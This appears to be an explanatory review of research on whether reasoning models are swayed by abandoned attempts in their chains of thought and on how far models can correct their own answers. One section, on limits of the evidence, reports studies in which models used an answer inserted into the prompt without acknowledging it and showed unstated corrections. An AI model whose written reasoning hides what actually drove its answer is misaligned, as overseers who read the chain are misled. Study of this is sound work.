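# Can reasoning models discard failed attempts? Evidence from long chains of thought and self-correction research

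## What happens when a reasoning model gives up on an attempt?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. On a hard problem, it usually tries one method, reaches a contradiction or a dead end, and starts on another, sometimes many times. Once researchers could read these chains, they began to study in earnest whether failed attempts keep affecting the work that follows.

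OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to show how much reasoning in long chains of thought could achieve, but OpenAI kept the chains and the training recipe private, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) recount in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable strength whose weights anyone could download and whose chains anyone could read. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), though scientists still disagree about what these systems are doing when they "reason".

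### How a chain of thought comes about

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software that runs it draws one, usually with some randomness. The new token joins the text and the step repeats. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, including the user's question and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, counts the chain of thought towards the context limit like any other text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide, gives the length of a chain as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

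The habit of changing course comes largely from training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the procedure for a preliminary version of the model, R1-Zero. The team took a language model without special reasoning training and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A response earned a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format, and the training algorithm then adjusted the model so that responses with above-average rewards became likelier and the rest less likely. This is reinforcement learning. The strength of the push on response *i* depends on its "advantage":

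Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and we count only the reward for correctness (1 or 0), each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Nobody graded the steps in between. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. Its chains grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. A chain that wanders through two wrong methods and ends on the right number earns the same reward for correctness as one that goes there directly. Training of this kind therefore favours recovery from failed attempts, but only as far as the recovery shows in the final answer. (R1 itself also learned from chains of thought that people had filtered and partly corrected, so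 Marjanović and colleagues warn against reading its human-sounding hesitations as a pure discovery of reinforcement learning.)

Here is an invented example. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 4 or of 6.

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so 25 + 16 = 41. Wait, 12 is on both lists, so this counts some numbers twice. Let me try blocks of 12 instead. Each block contains four such numbers, which in the first block are 4, 6, 8 and 12. Eight blocks reach 96 and give 32. Only 100 is left, so the answer is 33.

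The opening sum is a failed branch, a run of steps that the model starts and then abandons. Returning to an earlier point to try something else is called backtracking. But the 41 is still in the context when the model writes 33, and the model's attention mechanism, which uses earlier tokens to compute the next one, can still draw on it.

Marjanović and colleagues found a regular pattern in R1's chains. The model restates the problem, works through to a first answer, and then goes through further cycles, many of which begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Some cycles follow a new approach to the end. Others drop an approach after a line or two, though it may have been correct. Many merely re-examine an earlier approach, which the researchers call rumination. In one of their examples, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three friends together. It treats the three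 as a block and gets 720, which is correct. Then it fixes one friend's seat instead and gets 240, which counts only the seatings with that friend in the middle. In the thirteenth cycle it is back at 240 and has not settled on an answer, and by the twentieth it has a third candidate, 480.

### Three meanings of "discard"

Whether the model in the invented example discarded its first attempt depends on what "discard" means, and the experiments on this subject do not all test the same meaning.

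In the weakest sense, a model discards an attempt when it stops relying on the attempt's conclusion. Readers can see from the text that the model above does this, because it answers 33 instead of 41.

In a more demanding sense, giving up on an attempt means that it no longer influences what comes next. After the word "wait", the model would have to be as likely to reach 33 as if the sum had never appeared. Suppose the model keeps the 41 and tries to repair it by subtracting the numbers it counted twice. It takes these to be the multiples of 24, when they are the multiples of 12, and arrives at 37. The model has rejected 41 as the answer, but starting from it has still led to a wrong answer. An influence like this will not always be visible in the text, because the model need not mention it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, raise the same possibility for a draft, meaning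 a complete earlier solution that someone places in the prompt before the model tries again. The model may correctly judge the draft wrong and still drift towards similar errors. They call this pull, and the loss of accuracy that comes with it, contextual drag. They compare it with anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 and in which people's estimates are drawn towards a value they have just seen. The similarity in behaviour does not show that the cause is the same.

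Finally, discarding an attempt can mean removing its text from the context, which is usually done by the software around the model. OpenAI uses the word in this sense when it explains that reasoning tokens are "discarded" between the steps of a conversation while the questions and answers carry over. Anthropic removes the thinking from previous turns for its older models but keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. These rules apply only to completed turns, so they do not cut a failed branch out of a chain of thought that the model is still writing.

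Deleting a failed attempt may not remove its influence. If the attempt influenced later paragraphs, those paragraphs remain in the context. Deletion also removes any useful information from the failure. With no trace of a faulty sum in its context, a model may well write the same sum again.

### Measuring the influence

Since influence need not show in the text, researchers look for it in the results. The basic measure is a difference between two chances:

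drop in accuracy = P(correct answer without the failed attempt) − P(correct answer with the failed attempt in the context)

A result of zero means that the attempt does not affect accuracy, and a negative result means that it helps, perhaps by ruling out a bad method. The attempt could still influence the model when the result is zero, because the model could follow a different route and succeed just as often.

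Hard problems produce both more failed branches and more wrong answers, so a correlation between the two across ordinary chains doesn't show that one causes the other. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, reduce this problem by comparing chains written for the same question. They also edit chains, cutting one copy off just after a failed branch and another just before it, and let the model continue from each point. The two copies differ only in the branch, and the two models tested this way succeeded more often without it, by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points.

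Cheng and colleagues apply the same subtraction to whole drafts. They compare attempts that follow one or two wrong drafts with a baseline in which the context contains only the problem. They use only problems that a group of reference models had answered correctly at least twice and incorrectly at least twice, because a draft could show little effect on a problem that every model always solves or no model ever solves.

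Both designs require a chance of success, and a single answer does not provide one. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model with the same context may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Researchers therefore sample many answers and take the average. With *k* answers to a problem, and pᵢ equal to 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong,

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

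Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves when one answer per problem counts, and drawing more samples makes the estimate of that share more accurate. DeepSeek-AI drew 64 answers per problem on the AIME. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so with one answer each, a single lucky guess would raise the score by more than three points. Feng and colleagues drew eight continuations from each prefix, 11,520 in all. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate for any one chain. If the true chance of success is one in four, getting none right, or four, would not be surprising. Across the 80 chains they took from R1, the typical sampling error falls below two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop of eight points.

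### Two limits on the evidence

A model's chain of thought may not match the computation that leads to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence of such mismatches, including two patterns that matter here. In the first, a model corrects an error without saying so. For example, it calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 some lines later without mentioning the change. An error can therefore remain in the text even though the answer does not depend on it. In the second, a model uses information without acknowledging it. When experimenters inserted an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem, but the results show that text in the context can influence a model that never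 mentions it. A failed attempt presumably can too.

Even the word "wait" alone is weak evidence of a change of course. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts one only if the chain contains both such a cue and a material revision of the plan. Still, these cues are informative. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect which answer R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B were heading for. On easy factual questions, the probes could often detect the answer long before the text revealed it. However, backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes also registered a large shift.

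The accuracy-based measure partly avoids this difficulty. If deleting a passage changes how often the model succeeds, the passage had an effect, whether or not it accurately recorded the model's reasoning. But finding the failed branch still requires reading the chain. Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this step, and they state that they assume the text reflects the reasoning.

The other limit is access, because companies do not show outsiders the full reasoning of their strongest models. Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing. OpenAI also offers only summaries, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Editing the reasoning is harder still. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject requests that supply the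 start of the model's reply, so an outsider cannot give them an altered prefix to continue.

Most experiments use open-weight models such as R1, GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 because researchers can run them on their own machines and stop, edit and restart them at any token. Experiments that put a draft in the prompt can also use closed models, since any user can write a prompt. Cheng and colleagues could therefore test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though the cost limited them to competition mathematics. Both models now have stronger successors. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the branch-deletion experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, and the result might differ from R1's.

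## What has research on self-correction found?

Before models produced long chains of thought, researchers were already asking whether language models can recover from their own mistakes. They had a model answer a question, told it to review its answer, and counted the correct answers before and after. Within a year, the published results went from large gains in accuracy to losses. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the experimenters told the model between the two attempts.

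### Early experiments with a second attempt

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, then give feedback on it and use that feedback to rewrite it, up to four times. They kept every earlier answer and piece of feedback in the prompt because they expected the model to learn from its past mistakes and avoid repeating them. Contextual drag would have the opposite effect, with past mistakes in the prompt making the model more likely to repeat them.

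The loop raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. It worked well on tasks where an answer has many parts that a model can leave out. When GPT-4 was told to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the loop raised its score from 15 to 45. In mathematics, the gain was only 0.2 points for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and zero for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good, although a quarter of the answers were wrong. The gain rose above five points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers.

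Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the success that other groups had reported on reasoning tasks to outside help of this kind. They reran published methods on three tests where those methods had done well: GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once the model was right. The other version tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model corrects its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right.

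| Model and test | First answer (% right) | Loop stopped by the answer key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key makes such a difference because it stops the model from changing right answers, so the score can only go up. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked an untried option at random whenever the key marked its answer wrong would correct half its errors in two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, this program would reach about 88%. GPT-3.5 itself reached 89.7%, so very little of its gain requires insight into what went wrong.

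Without the answer key, the model has to decide which answers to keep. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suspected that the review prompt itself did harm, since asking a model to look for problems may push it towards another option when a multiple-choice question has several plausible ones.

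"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" makes two more criticisms. The first is about weak starting prompts. On a task that involves fitting many concepts into a sentence, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt when given a clearer initial instruction, which was higher than Self-Refine had reached after its revisions. Adding self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. The second is that a method that calls the model nine times should beat a majority vote among nine separate answers. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a vote among nine scored 88.2%. Every answer in the vote comes from a clean start (an attempt with only the problem in the context), so no answer can make another worse.

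Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these complaints into distinctions that later work still uses. They separate intrinsic self-correction from correction with external information, such as the output of a code interpreter or a web search, and from correction by models fine-tuned to do it. (Reinforcement learning can also train a model to correct itself.) They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses the correct answers, and unfair if the first attempt is weaker than it could have been. Self-Refine was unfair in places by that standard, because some worked examples in its prompts for the first attempt did not match the task, though its correction prompts were sound.

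They also separate three claims that people often confuse: that a model can improve its best first answer unaided, that it can do so with outside information, and that the final result is better than other methods would produce using the same computation. They found no convincing evidence that models can improve their answers unaided in general tasks. The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. They think the bottleneck is feedback, since models revise well enough when they are reliably told what is wrong.

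All of this work predates reasoning models. Even the survey covers papers only up to May 2024, before OpenAI released o1. We can infer little from the results about what current models can do, but the objections to the experimental designs apply equally to new experiments.

### When revising pays

A second attempt can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, and accuracy alone hides how much of each is going on. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two for 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. Call the share of wrong answers that revision repairs the recovery rate, and the share of right answers that it spoils the harm rate. Then

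change in accuracy = (1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate

On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 6.5 points. These rates suggest that the model can tell good answers from bad, but the gain also depended on how often its first answers were right. If they had been right more than 92% of the time, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy. A model that starts out more accurate therefore has to be more selective in its revisions to benefit from them.

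Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang tried five wordings of the request on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. A token limit complicates the results for reasoning models. In the GSM8K run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it cut off about half of the first chains of thought at 1,024 tokens, so the "first answer" there often came from unfinished reasoning.

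The same arithmetic explains a result in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. The paper trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics and then ran each problem of the MATH-500 test a second time with a sentence telling the model to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, or 23.3% of the wrong answers and 22.8% of the right ones. These rates were nearly equal, so accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, reconsidering would have lowered the accuracy of a model that was right more than about half the time.

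Newer models do somewhat better, especially where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models with no outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

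Stav and colleagues offer two reasons why the strongest models gain little: there is less left to fix, or the model has already corrected itself while reasoning. Their experiment cannot distinguish between them. It also compares the second answer only with the first, so it does not show whether revising works better than starting over with the same effort.

### Repeating the same kind of failure

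Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a task that, unlike mathematics and logic problems, has no answer key. The models had to produce new trick questions like those psychologists use in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where an obvious answer is wrong and a little thought gives the right one. Each question had to have both answers, be clear, need only simple arithmetic, and not copy a known question. In half the sessions the models invented questions, and in the other half they looked for existing ones from outside the test. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice, and tried again.

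The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. As with the results that used the answer key, this share could not fall, because only failed items went back to the model and valid ones stayed valid. Comparing retries with first tries is better, though still rough, because failures are concentrated in sessions that were going badly anyway. On average, a retry fixed about 27% of the failed items, while 23% of first tries succeeded. When the models had to invent questions, retries succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with 17% for first tries. Simply telling a model to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

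Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.4%) fell into the same category of failure as the original attempt. Much of this repetition would happen by chance because a few categories dominate. Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failures to estimate the chance rate and got 74.7%, about 11 points below the observed rate. In one session, o4-mini proposed the well-known riddle about lily pads that double every day, wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. On the retry, it defended the same riddle and proposed it again.

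The study can't establish whether the failed item causes the repetition. A model that tends to produce the lily-pad riddle might produce it again from an empty context, and the experiment has no clean start for comparison. The labels are also imperfect, since human coders agreed only moderately with the models that did the grading. The study does show that models, including reasoning models, can describe a rule fluently and break it in the next line. Based on the pass rates listed for each model, the five reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's reasoner) gained 22 points on average, as did the three others.

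### The same error in someone else's message

A model that leaves an error alone may not know any better, or it may know better and carry on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by moving the error. In one condition the experimenter writes the error into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the identical error stands in the user's message. The simplest items are as plain as "1 + 1 = 3", and the harder ones are multi-step maths solutions with a faulty step. Tsui defines the blind spot as

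blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A blind spot of zero means that the model recovers from an error equally well whether the error is in its own reply or supplied by the user, and 100% means that it recovers only when the user supplies the error. The average across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allowed this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

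Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode switched off recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. With "Wait" it recovered from 86.8%, slightly more than the same model in thinking mode. So the models had the relevant knowledge but weren't using it. However, every item in this benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In ordinary use it would also follow correct answers, and the harm rate would matter again.

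Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In common collections of example answers, the typical reply contains no words like "wait" or "however", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two collections of reasoning-model output, the medians are 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the test was largely about mathematics and almost none of the traces were.

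Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in a user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. The activity differed in a consistent direction, which seems to encode whose text it is. Shifting a model's activity along this direction, towards the state for a user's message, made the model correct more of the errors in its own reply. The word "Wait" hardly moves the activity in that direction, so it must prompt correction in some other way.

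Reasoning models mostly lack the blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of faulty school-maths solutions when they appeared in its own reply and 88.9% when they appeared in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest items. An experimenter planted these errors, and recovery from a model's own errors may differ. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors may be easy to spot because the model would never have made them.

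### Reflection within a chain of thought

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how reasoning models treat their own answers when nobody interferes. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open-weight models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter model to DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1), on five sets of competition and school mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line containing a candidate answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. The invented chain in the previous section, which gets 41 and then 33, has two candidates and one reflection between them.

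Each reflection falls into one of four types, according to whether the candidate before it and the candidate after it are right:

- Right to right: the model confirms a right answer.
- Wrong to right: the model corrects itself.
- Right to wrong: the model spoils a right answer.
- Wrong to wrong: the model either repeats the same wrong answer or moves to a different one, and Kang and colleagues count these separately.

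Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Stopping Qwen3-8B after one or three candidate answers, depending on the problem, reduced its token use by a quarter and its accuracy by 2.9 points.

Reasoning models could correct most of their errors before writing down any candidate answer and still produce the 2% figure, so it doesn't prove that they cannot correct themselves. The figure is also small because most first answers are right and leave nothing to correct, and because repeated confirmations dilute it. For example, a model that repairs an answer and then confirms it four times has made one correction in five reflections. The share of wrong first answers that end up right is more useful. Kang and colleagues list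 first and final accuracy for every model and test, which is enough to calculate a net version of this share, with spoiled answers subtracted from repaired ones. The results for two of the models follow.

| Test | R1-0528: first → final (% right) | Net share of wrong answers repaired | Qwen3-8B: first → final (% right) | Net share of wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67% | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% |
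| Olympiad Bench | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19% | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28% |
| AMC | 96.4 → 95.8 | below zero | 91.6 → 92.8 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4% | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3% | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9% |

This is far from a uniform 2%. On MATH-500, the easiest set, both models seem to repair two thirds of their wrong first answers. That share is probably too high, because R1-0528 had only about 24 wrong first answers there, and human checkers rejected about 6% of the candidates that the marking model had picked out. Some of those "wrong answers" may be intermediate results rather than proposed answers. The sample is larger on AIME 2025, where R1-0528's first answer was wrong in about 136 of 960 chains. All the reflection that followed reduced the number of wrong answers by about four.

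So on hard problems, a model that writes down a wrong answer tends to keep it. This doesn't show what the model did before writing that answer. On AIME 2025, R1-0528 wrote about 11,800 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,600 after it, so a count of the reflections that follow the first candidate leaves out three quarters of the text, including every method the model dropped before reaching a result. Wrong first candidates are also a biased sample of the model's errors, because they have already passed whatever checking the model did before writing them.

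The training experiments by Kang and colleagues give indirect evidence about the early part of the chain. They fine-tuned two small models on chains cut after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on chains with six candidates than after training on chains with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. If the models had learned to check more before answering, one would expect them to write more before the first answer, but they did not. They may have learned to check better without writing more, but the simpler explanation is that they made fewer mistakes to begin with. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training chains that contained a successful correction from none to all. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong candidate with a correct one only about 4% to 6% of the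 time.

*The Illusion of Insight* looks for changes of strategy anywhere in the chain, so it should catch some early corrections. It reports such shifts in 6.3% of more than a million chains, mostly from small models that the experimenters trained themselves. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of chains with a shift were right, compared with 16.44% of the rest. That contrast is misleading because more than four in five of the shifted chains come from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures are 14% and 33%, and the gap is about eight percentage points among chains for the same problem. Even this gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may well change strategy when its attempt is already going badly.

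The evidence on R1 in the same study is thin. The paper gives two different rates for R1's shifts on MATH-500, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. R1 also solved only a little over half the problems, whereas R1-0528 solved 98% in Kang and colleagues' study, so something in the set-up evidently lowered R1's score. Because only a revised plan counts as a shift, these rates also exclude every arithmetic slip that a model notices and fixes.

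Reasoning models can correct some errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrects most school-maths errors that someone else plants in its reply, and reasoning models repair some of their own wrong answers on easier problems. The firmest result is that on hard competition problems, the 2025 models R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B rarely got from a wrong first answer to a right final one. The counts are consistent with models having already corrected themselves before the first answer, but none of these studies measured how many errors they catch by then.

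## Do wrong steps in a model's own reasoning lower its chance of success?

On hard problems, a reasoning model writes most of its chain of thought before it proposes any answer, and it abandons many methods along the way. Feng and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, studied whether these abandoned attempts correlate with wrong answers and whether they cause them. They tested ten reasoning models: R1 and two smaller models trained on its output, three Qwen3 models, two GPT-OSS models, and two closed models whose chains users could read at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model answered each question 16 times. The questions were 300 competition problems from the HARP collection and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

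### From text to graph

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, turned every chain into a graph. Each distinct reasoning step became a node, beginning with the problem statement and ending with the final answer. Claude drew an arrow from step A to step B if B used something that A had established, and it coloured successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. When the chain moved on to a new method, the new attempt had to branch off from the earlier step it started from, and never from a dead end. Then

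failed-step fraction = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

A reasonable graph of the invented chain about the multiples of 4 or 6 has six nodes: the problem statement, the sum 25 + 16 = 41, the four numbers in each block of 12, the 32 numbers in eight blocks, the leftover 100, and the answer 33. Only the sum failed, so the failed-step fraction is 1/6, or about 0.17. The node for the four numbers in each block connects directly to the problem statement because it doesn't depend on the 41.

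A "failed" step here is one the model abandoned, whether or not it was wrong. In the other version of the example, the model keeps the 41, subtracts the multiples of 24 and answers 37. Each step feeds the next, so the failed-step fraction would be zero even though the answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues note that real chains can also end in a wrong answer with every node blue. They report no human check of the pink labels, so the measure depends on Claude's reading of the text.

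### Failed steps and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues compared the failed-step fraction with two simpler measures, the length of a chain in characters and the share of its text that reviews earlier work. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, labeled passages as progress or review, and its labels matched human labels for about 90% of the text.

To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers compared each chain only with others for the same question. They subtracted the question's average from each chain's measure, did the same for correctness, and correlated the results. For example, if a model solved a question in 12 of its 16 chains, a correct chain counts as +0.25 and an incorrect one as −0.75. The analysis leaves out questions that a model always or never solved.

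Shorter chains were more often correct for most models on both tests. Less reviewing also went with higher accuracy for most models, but with lower accuracy for Claude 3.7 in mathematics. Of the three measures, only the failed-step fraction correlated significantly with accuracy for all ten models on both tests, and a lower fraction always went with higher accuracy. In mathematics, the correlations were clearest at the three hardest of six difficulty levels.

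None of this shows that length or failed steps do harm. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, give good reason to doubt that length does, since models evidently write at length when an attempt is already going badly. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired short answers with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, which disappeared once the plan was the same. Across 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's distilled series, the longer answer of a pair was right only half a percentage point less often on MATH-500.

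Failed steps could likewise be a symptom, since a model that has misread a problem will start and abandon more methods than one that has understood it. Wang and Reid cannot confirm or exclude this because the two members of each pair share a plan, which removes most of the variation that the failed-step fraction measures.

Feng and colleagues next used the measures to choose between answers. They sampled 64 chains for each AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond question and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved every model on both tests, and raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Choosing the shortest chain, or the one with the least reviewing, usually helped less, and choosing by length did not help GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. Claude 3.7 drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers and was the weakest of the models at this mathematics, so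 the gains probably did not come just from Claude recognizing correct answers.

The gains from selection are weaker evidence of causation than the paper claims, because selection doesn't change any of the chains. A measure that is only correlated with failure would pick good answers just as well as one that tracks its cause. Selection works as a practical method, though it requires 64 attempts per problem, but the causal claim has to rest on the other experiment, in which the researchers edited the chains.

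### Cutting out the failed branch

For the edit, Feng and colleagues took 80 chains from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B that had ended in a wrong answer to a HARP problem. Claude identified the last good step before each failed branch and quoted the first 20 words of every step so that a program could find the steps in the original text. The researchers then let the model continue from the two copies described earlier, cut just after and just before the failed branch, and from a third in which a short summary replaced the branch. They tested the first and last failed branches in each chain separately, with eight continuations from every version and no length limit.

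| Model and branch | Branch kept (% right) | Branch removed | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the last failed branch from R1's reasoning made the model more than twice as likely to reach the right answer. It still failed in three out of four continuations, so much of the difficulty had other causes.

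Summarizing a failed attempt did worse than deleting it in all four comparisons. It should have done better if a record of the failure helped the model avoid repeating it. For R1 the difference is only about one point, so a brief note that something failed seems nearly harmless. For the first failed branch in GPT-OSS-120B's chains, the difference is about seven points, and the summary lost most of the gain from deletion.

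Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what follows even after the model backtracks, and that current models do not fully "unsee" their mistakes. It is less certain that the bias persists after backtracking, because the version with the branch ends where the failed steps end, and the model may not yet have written that it is giving up. Some continuations may therefore have kept following the failed approach. In those cases the experiment measured the harm of still being in a failed branch, which is easier to explain than a lasting influence from one the model has left.

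### Would any cut have helped?

All 240 chains ended in wrong answers, so cutting a late part of one removes some of what went wrong, whatever that part contains.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, work with a quantity that makes this problem exact. The potential of a partial chain is the chance that the model gets the answer right if it continues from there:

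potential after *t* tokens = P(right final answer, given the problem and the first *t* tokens)

A partial chain's potential, its chance of leading to a correct answer, is estimated from 128 continuations at each point. The average potential provably never falls as the chain grows among chains that end correctly. By the same logic, it never rises among chains that end incorrectly.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Its first step is equally likely to be A, from which it succeeds in 80% of continuations, or B, from which it succeeds in 20%. Averaged over all chains, the chance of success after the first step is still 50%. But four out of five chains that end wrong began with B, so new continuations from the first steps of those chains would succeed only 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of the time on average. Removing the first step from those chains raises the chance back to 50%,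 even if the model never abandoned either step.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of success from a clean start and *V* the potential at some later point. Then

average of *V* over chains that end wrong = *p* − Var(*V*) / (1 − *p*)

Var(*V*) is the variance of the potential across all the model's chains for the problem, right and wrong. In the example it is 0.09, and 0.5 − 0.09/0.5 gives the same 32%. The variance can only grow as the chains go on and their outcomes become settled, so the average for wrong chains keeps sinking until it reaches zero. (The formula is exact if the continuations use the same sampling settings as the original chains, which was only roughly true of the editing experiment.)

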